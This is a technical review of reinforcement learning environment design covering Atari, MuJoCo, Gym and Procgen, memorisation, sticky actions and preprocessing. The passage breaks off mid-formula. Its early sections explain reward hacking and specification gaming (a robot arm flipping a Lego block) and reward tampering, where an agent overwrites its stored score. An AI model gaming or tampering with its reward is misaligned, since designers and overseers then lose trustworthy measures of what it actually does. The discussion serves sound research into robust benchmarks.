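# Designing robust reinforcement learning environments: what Atari, MuJoCo, Procgen and other classic suites taught

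## What a reinforcement learning environment is and which suites shaped the field

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions. It acts inside a second program, the environment, which returns a number, the reward, after each action. An environment can be an Atari game, a simulation of a walking robot or a desktop with a web browser. Good environments take work to build, so researchers share them, and between 2013 and about 2022 much of the field trained and compared its agents on the same few collections, called suites. These suites had faults, and agents sometimes scored well without the skill the designers intended. Much of what people now know about building environments comes from finding and fixing those faults.

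### The loop and the mathematics behind it

A run, called an episode, begins when the environment resets to a starting state and returns a first observation, such as the pixels of a game screen. The agent chooses an action, and the environment carries it out and returns a new observation, a reward and a signal for whether the episode has ended. This repeats until the episode ends. The sum of an episode's rewards is the return, and the rule the agent uses to choose actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Training changes the policy to increase the return. *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) reduced the environment's side of this loop to two commands, reset and step, and the software library it describes became the usual way to write environments.

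An episode can end by termination or truncation, which early software tended to treat as the same thing. Termination means that the agent has reached a state that finishes the task, whether by success or failure. Truncation means that a time limit stopped the episode. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a car race. If the episode terminates after the last lap, a car that would crash just beyond the finish line loses no reward, so the agent can learn to drive that way. If a time limit truncates the episode instead, the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and the agent learns to drive as though the race continued.

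The standard mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, a reward function, and a probability distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend on the present state and action alone. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a demand on the state and not on the world: the state has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

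R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Often the agent sees only part of the state. For example, a single frame of a tennis game does not show which way the ball is moving. The model must then include a set of observations and a rule that links them to states, and it is called a "partially observable Markov decision process". Here, a reset draws a starting state and returns an observation of it, while a step draws the next state and returns an observation and a reward. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, argues that researchers are rarely explicit about how the mathematics maps onto the code they run. Wrappers are part of the problem. These pieces of code sit between agent and environment and change observations, actions,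 rewards or episode ends, which also changes the decision process.

In an example from Sutton and Barto, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. Its actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. Each can earns the robot a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, which receives a reward of −3 and starts the next step fully charged.

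The textbook leaves the remaining quantities as symbols, so suppose the following. A successful search brings in two cans and a spell of waiting brings in one. A search at high charge leaves the battery low half of the time. A search at low charge runs it flat half of the time, and then yields no cans. A three-step episode might go: high charge, search, +2; low charge, recharge, 0; high charge, search, +2. Its return, without discounting, is 4. Over 300 steps, three simple policies come out at roughly these averages:

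| Policy | Cans | Rescues | Return | Return if the programmer leaves out the rescue penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Search, but recharge when low | 400 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Search at any charge | 450 | 75 | 225 | 450 |

The penalty makes recharging the best policy. Without it, the agent would do best to run the battery flat again and again, because each rescue would recharge the battery without a trip to the base.

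### Why agents optimise the program as written

The agent receives observations and rewards but has no access to the designer's intention. Training increases whatever return the code computes, so if the designer leaves out a penalty, the agent learns a task without it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical agent that exploits a memory error in its reward code to collect enormous rewards, and explains that to the agent this is "not a bug, but simply how the environment works".

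This report therefore uses "reward hacking" to mean getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term in their title for much the same thing and describe a clear example. Researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

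Sutton and Barto also warn against rewarding the steps that usually lead to success. An agent rewarded for capturing chess pieces may learn to capture pieces and lose the game, so they advise rewarding only a win. This is good advice for chess, where the rules settle who has won, but it helps less when the final outcome is hard to specify, as in the Lego block example.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter definition. It compares the true reward function, which captures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent receives. The pair is hackable if some policy π′ has a higher expected return than another policy π under the proxy but a lower one under the true reward. The can-collecting robot's two reward functions meet this definition, because changing its policy from "recharge when low" to "search at any charge" raises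 the proxy return from 400 to 450 and cuts the true return from 400 to 225.

Leaving something out of the reward is not always harmful. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally. If the proxy reward counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no choice of rooms can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though it is worse under the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Their general result is discouraging, though. When all possible policies are considered, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant.

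This standard is strict because it counts any pair of policies, including ones that no training run would reach. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For the can-collecting robot, the base policy could be "recharge when low". Under that policy the battery never runs flat, so the proxy and true reward agree at every step, and a programmer watching the robot would not notice the missing penalty. The two rewards diverge only once training moves the robot into situations that the base policy avoided.

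The same reasoning explains why a flaw in an environment can go unnoticed for years. A weak learning algorithm may never find the loophole and may settle for something close to the intended behaviour, while a stronger one finds it. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that correct specification matters more as algorithms improve. They also note that an agent that exploits a loophole has succeeded for someone who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given reward, but has failed for someone who wanted the blocks stacked. Benchmark users have usually wanted some of both, which is one reason disputes over "cheating" agents can be hard to settle.

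Reward tampering is a more drastic variety, in which the agent alters the mechanism that computes its reward. The textbook model places that mechanism outside the agent, where the agent can't change it arbitrarily. On a real computer, though, the score is stored in memory, and an agent with broad enough powers might be able to overwrite it. Skalse and colleagues classify tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

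### The suites, from Atari to Gymnasium

The Arcade Learning Environment, published in a journal in 2013, turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into reinforcement learning tasks. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it on an open-source emulator and tested agents on 55 games, usually using the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward. They wanted to measure general competence, and they valued the games partly because outsiders had written them, which kept the experimenters' own bias out of the tasks. It also meant that the scores were used for a purpose the games' designers had not planned for. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, caution that a high score is not necessarily a sign of progress. They also had to deal with the emulated console being fully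 deterministic.

Unlike Atari games, simulated robots have no built-in score, so researchers wrote the reward formulas themselves. They built tasks such as walking with MuJoCo, a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012, which computes how jointed bodies move and collide. Many people encountered these tasks through Gym, which OpenAI launched in April 2016 to make algorithms easier to compare. Brockman and colleagues gave the robots the same interface as the Atari games, small-board Go and a set of textbook control problems, and gave every environment a version number so that results would stay comparable.

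In December 2016 OpenAI tried to extend the interface to any program a person can operate. *Universe* (2016) gave the agent the pixels of a remote desktop and let it send keyboard and mouse events. The aim was to train a single agent that could apply its experience to unfamiliar tasks. The first release had about a thousand environments, mostly Flash games, but only a hundred had a reward function. OpenAI later replaced Universe with Gym Retro, which returned to emulated consoles. Gym Retro first appeared in April 2018 with 30 Sega games, as the platform for OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), and *Gym Retro* (2018) brought the total to over 1,000 games in May. It was meant for studying generalisation, meaning whether an agent that has learned one game or level can cope with another.

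Commercial games have a fixed number of levels, which limits that kind of study. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019) therefore uses procedural generation, in which an algorithm creates levels from a random seed, for its 16 small games. Researchers can train an agent on one set of levels and test it on levels it has never seen, generating as many as they like for each purpose. The first of the 16 games, CoinRun, began as a separate environment.

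MineRL BASALT, a 2021 competition organised by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, had no programmed reward. Its four Minecraft tasks included making a waterfall and building a house in the style of a village. Such tasks are hard to score with code, so people watched recordings of the agents and judged which had done better.

In October 2022 the Farama Foundation (2022) announced itself as a nonprofit that would maintain open-source reinforcement learning software, and Gym's maintainers moved their work to Gymnasium, a continuation of Gym. Gym no longer receives updates. Towers and colleagues kept Gym's basic design but made termination and truncation separate signals.

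### What takes the environment's place for a language model

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, using environments that have the same parts under other names. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning environments, counts generated text and calls to other software as actions. Suppose a model has to repair a bug. The episode opens with a task statement that describes the bug, just as a game opens with its first screen after a reset. The sandbox, an isolated computer that holds the faulty code, corresponds to the console, which stores the state and changes it in response to actions. The model acts by writing text and calling tools, for instance to open a file or run a command, and the tool's output is the next observation. A harness, the code around the model that formats observations, offers the tools and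 keeps notes, corresponds to the wrapper in an Atari experiment. The episode terminates when the model submits its answer, and a limit on steps or on the amount of text truncates it. A grader replaces the score counter. It may be a program that runs tests or compares the answer with a key, a second model that learned to predict people's preferences, or a person. In many such tasks the only reward comes at the end. The collection of tasks corresponds to a game's levels, but all levels of a game normally share one scoring routine, while thousands of programming tasks may each need their own tests, which a person or a model has to write.

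## Memorised action sequences in Atari and the sticky-actions fix

The Atari 2600 has no built-in source of random numbers, and the original Arcade Learning Environment was deterministic. A game always started in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. An agent could therefore find one good sequence of actions and replay it without looking at the screen, which is called an open-loop policy. Researchers wanted to measure the ability to react to observations, which requires a closed-loop policy.

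People who played the same cartridges did encounter some randomness, and *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) explains where it came from. Games commonly drew their random numbers from a routine that produces a fixed but irregular-looking series. The cartridge fixed the starting point, so programmers advanced the series once per frame, even during the title screen. A person waits for a slightly different time before each game, so each game began at a different point in the series. If an agent starts on the same frame every time and makes the same moves, the bat in Adventure, which steals and hides items at random, also does the same things every time.

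In some games, a reset could leave the console's timers and memory in different states. According to Machado and colleagues, the environment's developers also removed this last source of variation by adding code that guarantees a single starting state.

### The Brute

Some of the same researchers designed an algorithm, the Brute, to exploit this determinism. It stores everything it has tried as a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action, and each node is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. In a deterministic game, taking a given action from a given node always leads to the same next node and reward, so the Brute needs to try each branch only once to determine its result. In a random game, it would need many tries to estimate the probability of each outcome.

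After each episode the Brute works backwards from the end and updates the value of every action it took:

q(h, a) = r + the largest q(h′, b) over all next actions b

Here h is the history before the action a, r is the reward for the action, and h′ is the resulting history. Actions the Brute has never tried have a value of minus infinity, so they never supply the largest value. This makes q a lower bound on what the Brute can earn from this point, because it has already earned that much.

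Suppose a game lasts three steps. In the first episode the Brute plays left, fire, left and earns 0, 10 and 0 points, so the opening "left" gets a value of 10. In the second episode it repeats the first two actions but ends with "fire", which earns 20. The first two actions are now each worth 10 + 20 = 30. From then on the Brute plays left, fire, fire until a random deviation earns a higher score.

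The Brute rarely deviates at random, and does so even less at nodes it has visited often. Its search therefore concentrates on variations of a few promising sequences, which is necessary because the full tree is far too big to explore. In experiments by Machado and colleagues, an agent chose among 18 actions up to 3,600 times per episode. The Brute's histories include observations, but these make no difference in a deterministic game, where the actions alone determine what appears on the screen.

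The Brute is crude, but in a 2015 comparison by Bellemare and colleagues it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues later compared it with two learning algorithms on five games. The first, Deep Q-Networks (DQN), trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how much reward each action will lead to. The second, Sarsa(λ) with Blob-PROST features, makes the same kind of estimate with a linear formula based on the positions of coloured blobs. Each agent played 50 million frames, and its score is the average over its last 100 training episodes. Machado and colleagues then repeated the experiment with sticky actions, where the environment sometimes repeats the previous action instead of executing the new one.

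| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Linear learner | Linear learner, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

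In the deterministic games, the Brute beat both learners on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost on the other three. This is weaker than the earlier result of 45 out of 55, but that comparison used a different protocol and older competitors. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell by between 62% and 100%, while DQN's never fell by more than 11%. Each unexpected repeat moves the Brute onto a different branch of its tree, and it soon reaches a part it has never visited.

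Hausknecht and Stone had already seen a similar pattern in another kind of agent, neural networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm. They compared networks evolved on the deterministic games with networks evolved on games in which 0.5% of actions were random. The first set scored higher under deterministic conditions, but replacing as few as one action in 200 with a random one was enough to severely disrupt its play. These networks received information from the screen, so an agent can memorise actions even when its design lets it use screen input.

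They wanted a kind of randomness that would lower the scores of the memorising networks without affecting the others, and they tested three kinds on 61 games. Starting an episode with up to 499 idle frames lowered the scores of both sets. Random actions disrupted the memorising networks. Repeating the last action for an extra frame disrupted them just as much and had very little effect on the other set. Machado and colleagues, including Hausknecht, turned this third method into the standard fix.

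### How sticky actions work

On every frame, the environment has probability ς of repeating the action it executed on the previous frame. Otherwise, it executes the agent's new action. Machado and colleagues set ς to 0.25.

The sticky-actions design had three aims: the executed action should depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action, the games should become no harder for algorithms that don't rely on determinism, and the change should be easy to make without altering the emulator. The first aim limits how much the mathematical model has to change. The console's memory no longer contains everything that affects the next frame, but adding the last executed action to the state fixes this.

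How late do actions arrive? Suppose the agent switches from left to right and keeps pressing right. On each frame the environment repeats "left" with probability ς, until the first frame on which it accepts "right". After that the old action and the new one are the same, so stickiness has no further effect. For a delay of exactly k frames, the environment has to repeat "left" k times and then accept "right":

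P(delay of k frames) = ςᵏ(1 − ς)

Machado and colleagues print this as (1 − ς)ᵏς, which swaps the two probabilities. At ς = 0.25, their formula gives an action a 25% chance of arriving on time, but they state just before it that 25% is the chance of it being late. The corrected formula gives a 75% chance of no delay, about 19% for a delay of one frame and about 5% for two.

With probability ς the agent loses one frame and is back where it started, so the mean delay m, in frames, satisfies m = ς(1 + m), which gives m = ς/(1 − ς). For ς = 0.25 this is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds at the console's 60 frames per second. The misprinted formula would give a mean of three frames.

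The derivation assumes that the environment repeats the action it last executed. If it instead repeated the action the agent last chose, an agent that switched from left to right and kept choosing right would see the switch delayed by at most one frame. The notation in the original rule allows both readings. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as the chosen action and tests repeating the executed action as an alternative. The current Atari documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, specifies the executed action.

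An average delay of a third of a frame is mostly harmless to an agent that watches the screen. In the five-game experiment each decision lasted five frames, so the chance that a decision never took effect was at most 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. If a blind agent replays a memorised sequence with 100 changes of action, the chance that all of them execute on time is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion, and on average 25 will be late. Many late actions do no harm by themselves, since single actions have little effect in most Atari games. But a blind agent never corrects the small displacement that a late action causes, so it makes all its later moves from slightly the wrong place.

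Judging by the table, the second design aim holds only approximately. Machado and colleagues conclude that only the Brute suffered substantially, yet the linear learner lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. Individual runs varied widely, especially on Asterix, but chance is an unlikely explanation because each figure averages 24 runs and both drops are several times the standard error of the difference between the averages. The linear learner may also have been exploiting determinism a little, or sticky actions may make those two games slightly harder for every agent. DQN's score did not fall on Space Invaders, which favours the first explanation for that game, but it did fall on Asterix. The Farama Foundation cautions that a repeat probability of 0.25 can lower agents' scores, so a fair comparison has to use the same setting for every agent.

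### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several other ways of adding randomness, and the variety made it hard to compare scores across papers. Two of them change only the start of an episode. In one, the agent has to do nothing (a "no-op") for a random number of frames before it can play. In the other, it takes over at a random point in a recorded human game. Both then leave the agent in full control, but the rest of the game is still deterministic. A program like the Brute can learn a separate sequence for each starting state, and Machado and colleagues note that such programs still perform well.

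Each of these methods has its own difficulties. Machado and colleagues report that waiting makes no difference in Freeway, although Hausknecht and Stone, who used much longer waits, saw the memorising agent's score change in every game except Pitfall. With human starts, somebody has to choose the starting states, and the choice affects what a score means. For example, a full game of Pong offers 21 points, but an agent that takes over late in the game cannot reach that total.

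The remaining methods act throughout the episode, and Q\*bert is a good test of them. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life after one wrong move at the edge. If the environment replaces some actions with random ones, the agent can fall off because of a move it never chose. Random delays can also make it fall. Suppose the agent releases the joystick in mid-hop so that it will stop on an edge cube. The old move stays in force until the delay ends, so if the agent lands before then, it hops again and falls.

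With sticky actions, the environment has a 0.25 chance on each frame of repeating the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. If the agent releases the joystick three frames before it lands, the old move is still in force at the landing only if the environment has repeated it three times in a row, which has a probability of 0.25³, or one in 64. A careful agent can reduce the risk further by releasing the joystick earlier, which is the kind of closed-loop skill the benchmark is supposed to reward.

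OpenAI Gym used random frame skips, in which each action lasts for a random number of frames. This is the closest alternative to sticky actions, but the agent cannot respond to events until the skip ends. New actions also take effect at once, which gives the agent perfect reaction time. Finally, a fixed discount per decision covers varying lengths of game time.

The last option is to keep the game running while the agent computes its next move, just as the world around a physical robot keeps changing while it computes. This asynchronous play discourages memorisation without any artificial noise, but the results depend on the hardware, and a fast enough connection makes the game deterministic again.

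Most of this comparison is based on reasoning about how each method works. Machado and colleagues measured how sticky actions affected their three algorithms but did not measure the effects of the alternatives, and Hausknecht and Stone measured three methods on one family of agents. The reasoning is convincing for start-state methods, because an agent can still memorise action sequences in a game that is deterministic after its first frame. It is less conclusive for random frame skips, whose drawbacks may matter little in many games.

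The Arcade Learning Environment added sticky actions, though whether they are on by default depends on the version. In the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, the maintainers urge researchers to use the default level of randomness and report the setting. The foundation's source code for Gymnasium also includes a wrapper that adds sticky actions to other environments.

### What sticky actions leave untested

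Sticky actions expose blind play only where timing matters. Hausknecht and Stone point out that sticky actions would not affect a policy that always selects the same action. Some tasks also tolerate a lot of mistiming, and a fixed rhythm of joint movements can make some simulated MuJoCo robots walk.

A bigger limitation is that an agent can base its actions on the screen and still have memorised the levels it trained on. Zhang and colleagues showed this with small mazes. Their neural network agents had to collect two objects worth a point each, avoid two that each subtracted a point, and finish by picking up a key worth 0.1. The best possible score was 2.1. A random seed fixed the layout of each maze, so the researchers could train agents on a chosen number of mazes and test them on new ones.

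In the simplest mazes, the best agents trained on 10 levels and the best agents trained on 10,000 levels all scored 2.1 on their training levels. On new levels, the first group averaged −0.1 and the second 2.1. When the researchers added sticky actions to the training levels, the two groups' scores were almost identical at every degree of stickiness, even though only the second group could play new mazes.

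The reason is that a repeated action only moves the agent a square or so from its usual path. The agent probably visited that square during training, because its policy was slightly random, and has learned what to do from there. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "soft" lookup table. The agent's policy is closed-loop, so it passes the test that the Brute fails, but what it has learned applies only to those 10 mazes.

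They also made mazes in which memorisation was the only way to succeed. In each training level, they reversed the reward of every object with probability one half, so a diamond might add a point in one maze and subtract one in the next. Agents trained on 1,000 of these levels still averaged 2.0 on them, against −0.1 on new levels. Neither sticky actions nor random starting positions during training prevented the memorisation.

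Random starting positions were sometimes better at detecting memorisation. One agent trained on 10 levels had solved a maze almost perfectly, but when Zhang and colleagues started it elsewhere in the same maze, it stayed stuck in a corner until time ran out. An agent trained on 1,000 levels with random rewards coped with the same kind of change because it had learned to navigate mazes as well as which objects to collect in each one. The researchers therefore recommend testing on a separate set of levels, even when the environment is random.

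Nothing chases the agent in a maze, and a late step usually delays it only a little, whereas in an Atari game a late step may lose it a life. Sticky actions might therefore expose more memorising agents in Atari than they did in the mazes, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the method's usefulness depends on the task. But sticky actions can't measure performance on new levels if the agent never plays any.

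Sticky actions also cover only one of the five kinds of uncertainty that *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) distinguishes, in which the executed action may differ from the chosen one. The other four are random events that the agent does not cause, rules that change over time, observations that are hard to interpret, and observations that lack important information. To study these kinds of uncertainty, the researchers modified four Atari games and trained two agents, DreamerV3 and STORM, on each version. Both agents learn a model that predicts how the game will respond.

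In ordinary Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks, DreamerV3 averaged 60.7 points and STORM 24.2. When a quarter of the hits on blocks did not count, DreamerV3's average fell to 13.8 and STORM's to 16.4. When the ball was invisible for part of its path, they fell to 10.7 and 12.1. Both changes make the game harder for any player, so some loss was inevitable. The size of DreamerV3's drop is uncertain because its score in the ordinary game varied widely over only three training runs. Scores were also low in a test of unreliable actions, but that test replaced 30% of actions with random ones, so it is not evidence about sticky actions.

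The researchers ran a more informative test of the agents' predictions in Bank Heist, giving the robber a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of landing in a different city. Over 1,000 steps of repeating one action, the variance of the game's state was about 300 higher than in the ordinary game. The variance that the two agents predicted rose by about 0.01 or less, so their models had barely captured the new randomness.

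A good score did not guarantee robustness either. In another version of Bank Heist, which hid the city blocks in three quarters of the frames, DreamerV3 averaged 850 points and STORM 43. Barsainyan and colleagues found that DreamerV3 avoided most of the hidden areas by staying near the city gates, robbing nearby banks and moving from one city to the next.

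## Atari preprocessing settings that change the task

Atari agents usually play a slightly different game from the one people play, because wrappers drop most of the frames, shrink the picture, rescale the points and sometimes end the episode early. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced several of these steps along with DQN. A 2015 follow-up added more, and most Atari research since has used the resulting pipeline.

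Castro uses this pipeline to show how much a task as coded can differ from its textbook description. The settings change the state, actions and transition rule, which are nominally the screen, the joystick positions and the emulator. They also change the rewards and starting states. The last column of this table largely follows Castro's mapping.

| Setting | Usual value | What it changes in the decision process |
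|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 4 frames per action | Observations and transitions |
| Max-pooling | Last 2 frames | Observations |
| Greyscale and resizing | 84 × 84 pixels | Observations |
| Frame stacking | 4 images | Observations |
| Reward clipping | −1, 0 or +1 | Rewards |
| No-op start | Up to 30 idle frames | Starting states |
| Life-loss ending | On or off, depending on the library | Transitions |
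| Reduced action set | Varies by game | Actions |
| Time cap | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) | Length of an episode |

### What the agent sees

With a frame skip of four, the environment repeats each action for four frames, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second instead of 60. Running the emulator takes much less computation than choosing an action, so the agent can play roughly four times as many games in the same time. But it can't time a move to the exact frame, and it misses what happens between decisions.

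With a frame skip of four, the agent missed the lasers in Space Invaders. Atari programmers often drew an object only on every other frame, because 1970s television screens faded slowly enough to keep it visible. If a laser appears only on odd-numbered frames, an agent that sees frames 4, 8, 12 and so on never sees it, while an agent that sees frames 3, 6, 9, 12 and so on sees it half the time. Mnih and colleagues therefore used a frame skip of three for this one game.

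Max-pooling removes the need for such exceptions. For each pixel, the wrapper takes the brighter value from the last two frames of the skip, so an object drawn on either frame normally shows up. This does the agent little harm, although a fast-moving object can appear in two places at once.

The next step discards colour and detail. The console's picture has 210 × 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours. Converting it to greyscale and shrinking it to 84 × 84 pixels cuts each image from about 100,000 numbers to about 7,000. The square shape is a historical accident: Mnih and colleagues cropped the picture because their graphics-card software expected square inputs. Many later pipelines squeeze the whole screen into the square instead. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual formula for brightness:

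Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

Here R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. A pure red of 255 and a pure green of 130 both convert to a gray value of 76, so the agent can tell objects in these two colors apart only by shape, position or movement.

The wrapper stacks the last four processed images into one observation to show which way things are moving. These images span about a quarter of a second, and a network without memory can't use anything that happened earlier, such as what was in the room the player has just left. For one phase of training on Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many connected rooms, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* adds a fifth image showing the screen at the moment of the latest reward.

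Castro trained DQN on five games with different frame skips and stack sizes and found that both settings could change its scores greatly. Castro concluded that the screen is only an observation and that Atari is partially observable. Mnih and colleagues had addressed this in theory by defining the state as the whole history of screens and actions, but their network received only the last four images.

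### What the agent values

Point scales vary widely between games, and larger rewards produce larger learning steps, so a learning rate that suits one game can fail in another. Mnih and colleagues replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 during training. They warned that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones.

Suppose an agent has time to shoot either one spaceship worth 200 points or three small targets worth 10 points each, 30 in total. After clipping, the spaceship is worth 1 and the targets are worth 3 in total, so an agent that learns well from the clipped rewards will shoot the targets instead of the spaceship. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the clipped reward is a hackable proxy for the score.

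Reward clipping also changes the task in Bowling. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, report that their agents learned to avoid strikes and spares because knocking pins down one at a time earns more clipped rewards. Their strongest agent scored about 30 points at the end of training, compared with 23 for random play and 300 for a perfect game.

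Bowling is an extreme case. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) points out that many Atari games happen to suit an agent that collects as many rewards as possible, whatever their size. Clipping also helped single agents learn many games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained single agents to play 57 games, and the baseline agent's median score was almost 60% of the human level with clipping but close to 0% without it.

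PopArt lets an agent learn from unclipped rewards. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced it under the name Pop-Art. The network predicts a normalised value n, and the algorithm recovers the real value as μ + σn, where μ and σ track the average and spread of the values it is learning. The 2016 agent learned to shoot the mothership in Time Pilot quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. Although PopArt does not need clipping, its median score in the later 57-game experiment was slightly higher with clipping, at 110% of the human level compared with 101% without.

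Pohlen, Piot and colleagues (2018), in *Observe and Look Further*, compress the predicted values instead of the rewards. Their function is roughly

h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1

for positive z, plus a small multiple of z. In the spaceship example, 200 becomes 13.2 and 30 becomes 4.6, so the spaceship stays ahead. Their agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 games, but it also learned from human demonstrations and used a higher discount factor, so the result does not isolate the effect of the compression.

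Discounting also creates a mismatch, because researchers train agents on discounted rewards but report undiscounted scores. With the common discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 decisions away (less than seven seconds at the usual frame skip) counts for 37% as much as an immediate one. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats both clipping and discounting as ways to have agents optimise a handcrafted objective instead of the one that researchers evaluate.

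### Starts, lives, buttons and time limits

The random wait of a no-op start lasts at most half a second, and some games still don't begin until the player presses a button. In Breakout, the agent has to press fire to serve the ball at the start and after each lost life. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents could get stuck at this point for long periods and fill their memory with useless experience. Some libraries press the button at each reset, so the agent doesn't need to learn this step, at least at the start of the game.

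Many games give the player several lives, and many researchers end a training episode when the agent loses one. DQN normally values an action at its reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, but it counts only the reward if the action ends the episode. Suppose an agent is about to lose a life and could expect to earn a discounted 50 points with the next one. The fatal move is worth nearly 50 if the episode continues and nothing if it ends, so ending the episode gives the agent a much stronger reason to avoid the move. But it also prevents the agent from learning that sacrificing a life is sometimes worthwhile.

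Machado and colleagues note that ending an episode when the agent loses a life can help or harm the agent. They recommend ending an episode only when the game is over, partly because the life counter is game-specific information. Castro found that this setting could have a large effect on DQN's scores. Ending episodes on life loss is off by default in the common libraries Dopamine and Gymnasium and on in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so two researchers who accept the defaults can train on different tasks without noticing.

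A related setting, called life information, lets the game continue after a lost life but tells the learning algorithm that an episode has ended. The agent gets the same warning about death and also sees more of the later game. Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, report results for their agent on five games with and without it:

| Game | Without life information | With life information |
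|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 |

With life information, the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores on a scale where 1 is the human level, rose from 7.74 to 12.18. The gain varied widely between games, and the score on Double Dunk, a basketball game with no lives, did not change. Clark and colleagues conclude that results with life information can't validly be compared with results without it. The agent did score more points, but a reader could easily credit them to a better algorithm.

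Restricting the action set also gives the agent information about the game. The joystick has nine positions, each with or without the fire button, which makes 18 actions. By default, most libraries offer only the actions that have a distinct effect in the game, so the agent doesn't have to discover which ones matter. Castro found that the choice of action set can also change scores considerably. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the reduced set for some games differed between versions of the standard Atari library, which caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce DQN's score in Breakout.

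People played Breakout and Pong with a paddle controller, a dial that moves the bat smoothly. The environment replaces the dial with separate left and right moves, even when the agent can use all 18 actions.

The last setting is the time cap. Researchers have commonly stopped each game after 30 minutes, but Machado and colleagues stopped it after five. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed and is six times higher under the longer cap. The cap also hides differences between strong agents. Toromanoff and colleagues note that three leading agents had almost identical scores in several games because all three had reached the limit. They also think a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 is almost certainly an error, because earning that many points in 30 minutes seems impossible.

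Their alternative, SABER (Standardized Atari Benchmark for general Reinforcement learning algorithms), ends an episode if the agent goes five minutes without any reward, which deals with games that freeze because of an emulator bug. Otherwise the agent can play for up to 100 hours. This allows a fairer comparison with human records, some of which took several hours.

The new limit never stops an agent that repeatedly collects the same small bonus, as one did in Bank Heist. It could also cut off an agent making slow progress. Five minutes is 4,500 decisions at the usual frame skip, and Machado and colleagues note that a player may need thousands of actions to reach the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge.

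### How much the settings changed Rainbow's score

Toromanoff and colleagues also measured the combined effect of several settings on Rainbow, a 2018 agent that adds six improvements to DQN. They trained it with sticky actions, all 18 actions and no information about lives, as Machado and colleagues recommend, and kept the 30-minute cap for comparison with the original results. They expressed each score as

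s = (a − r) / |w − r|

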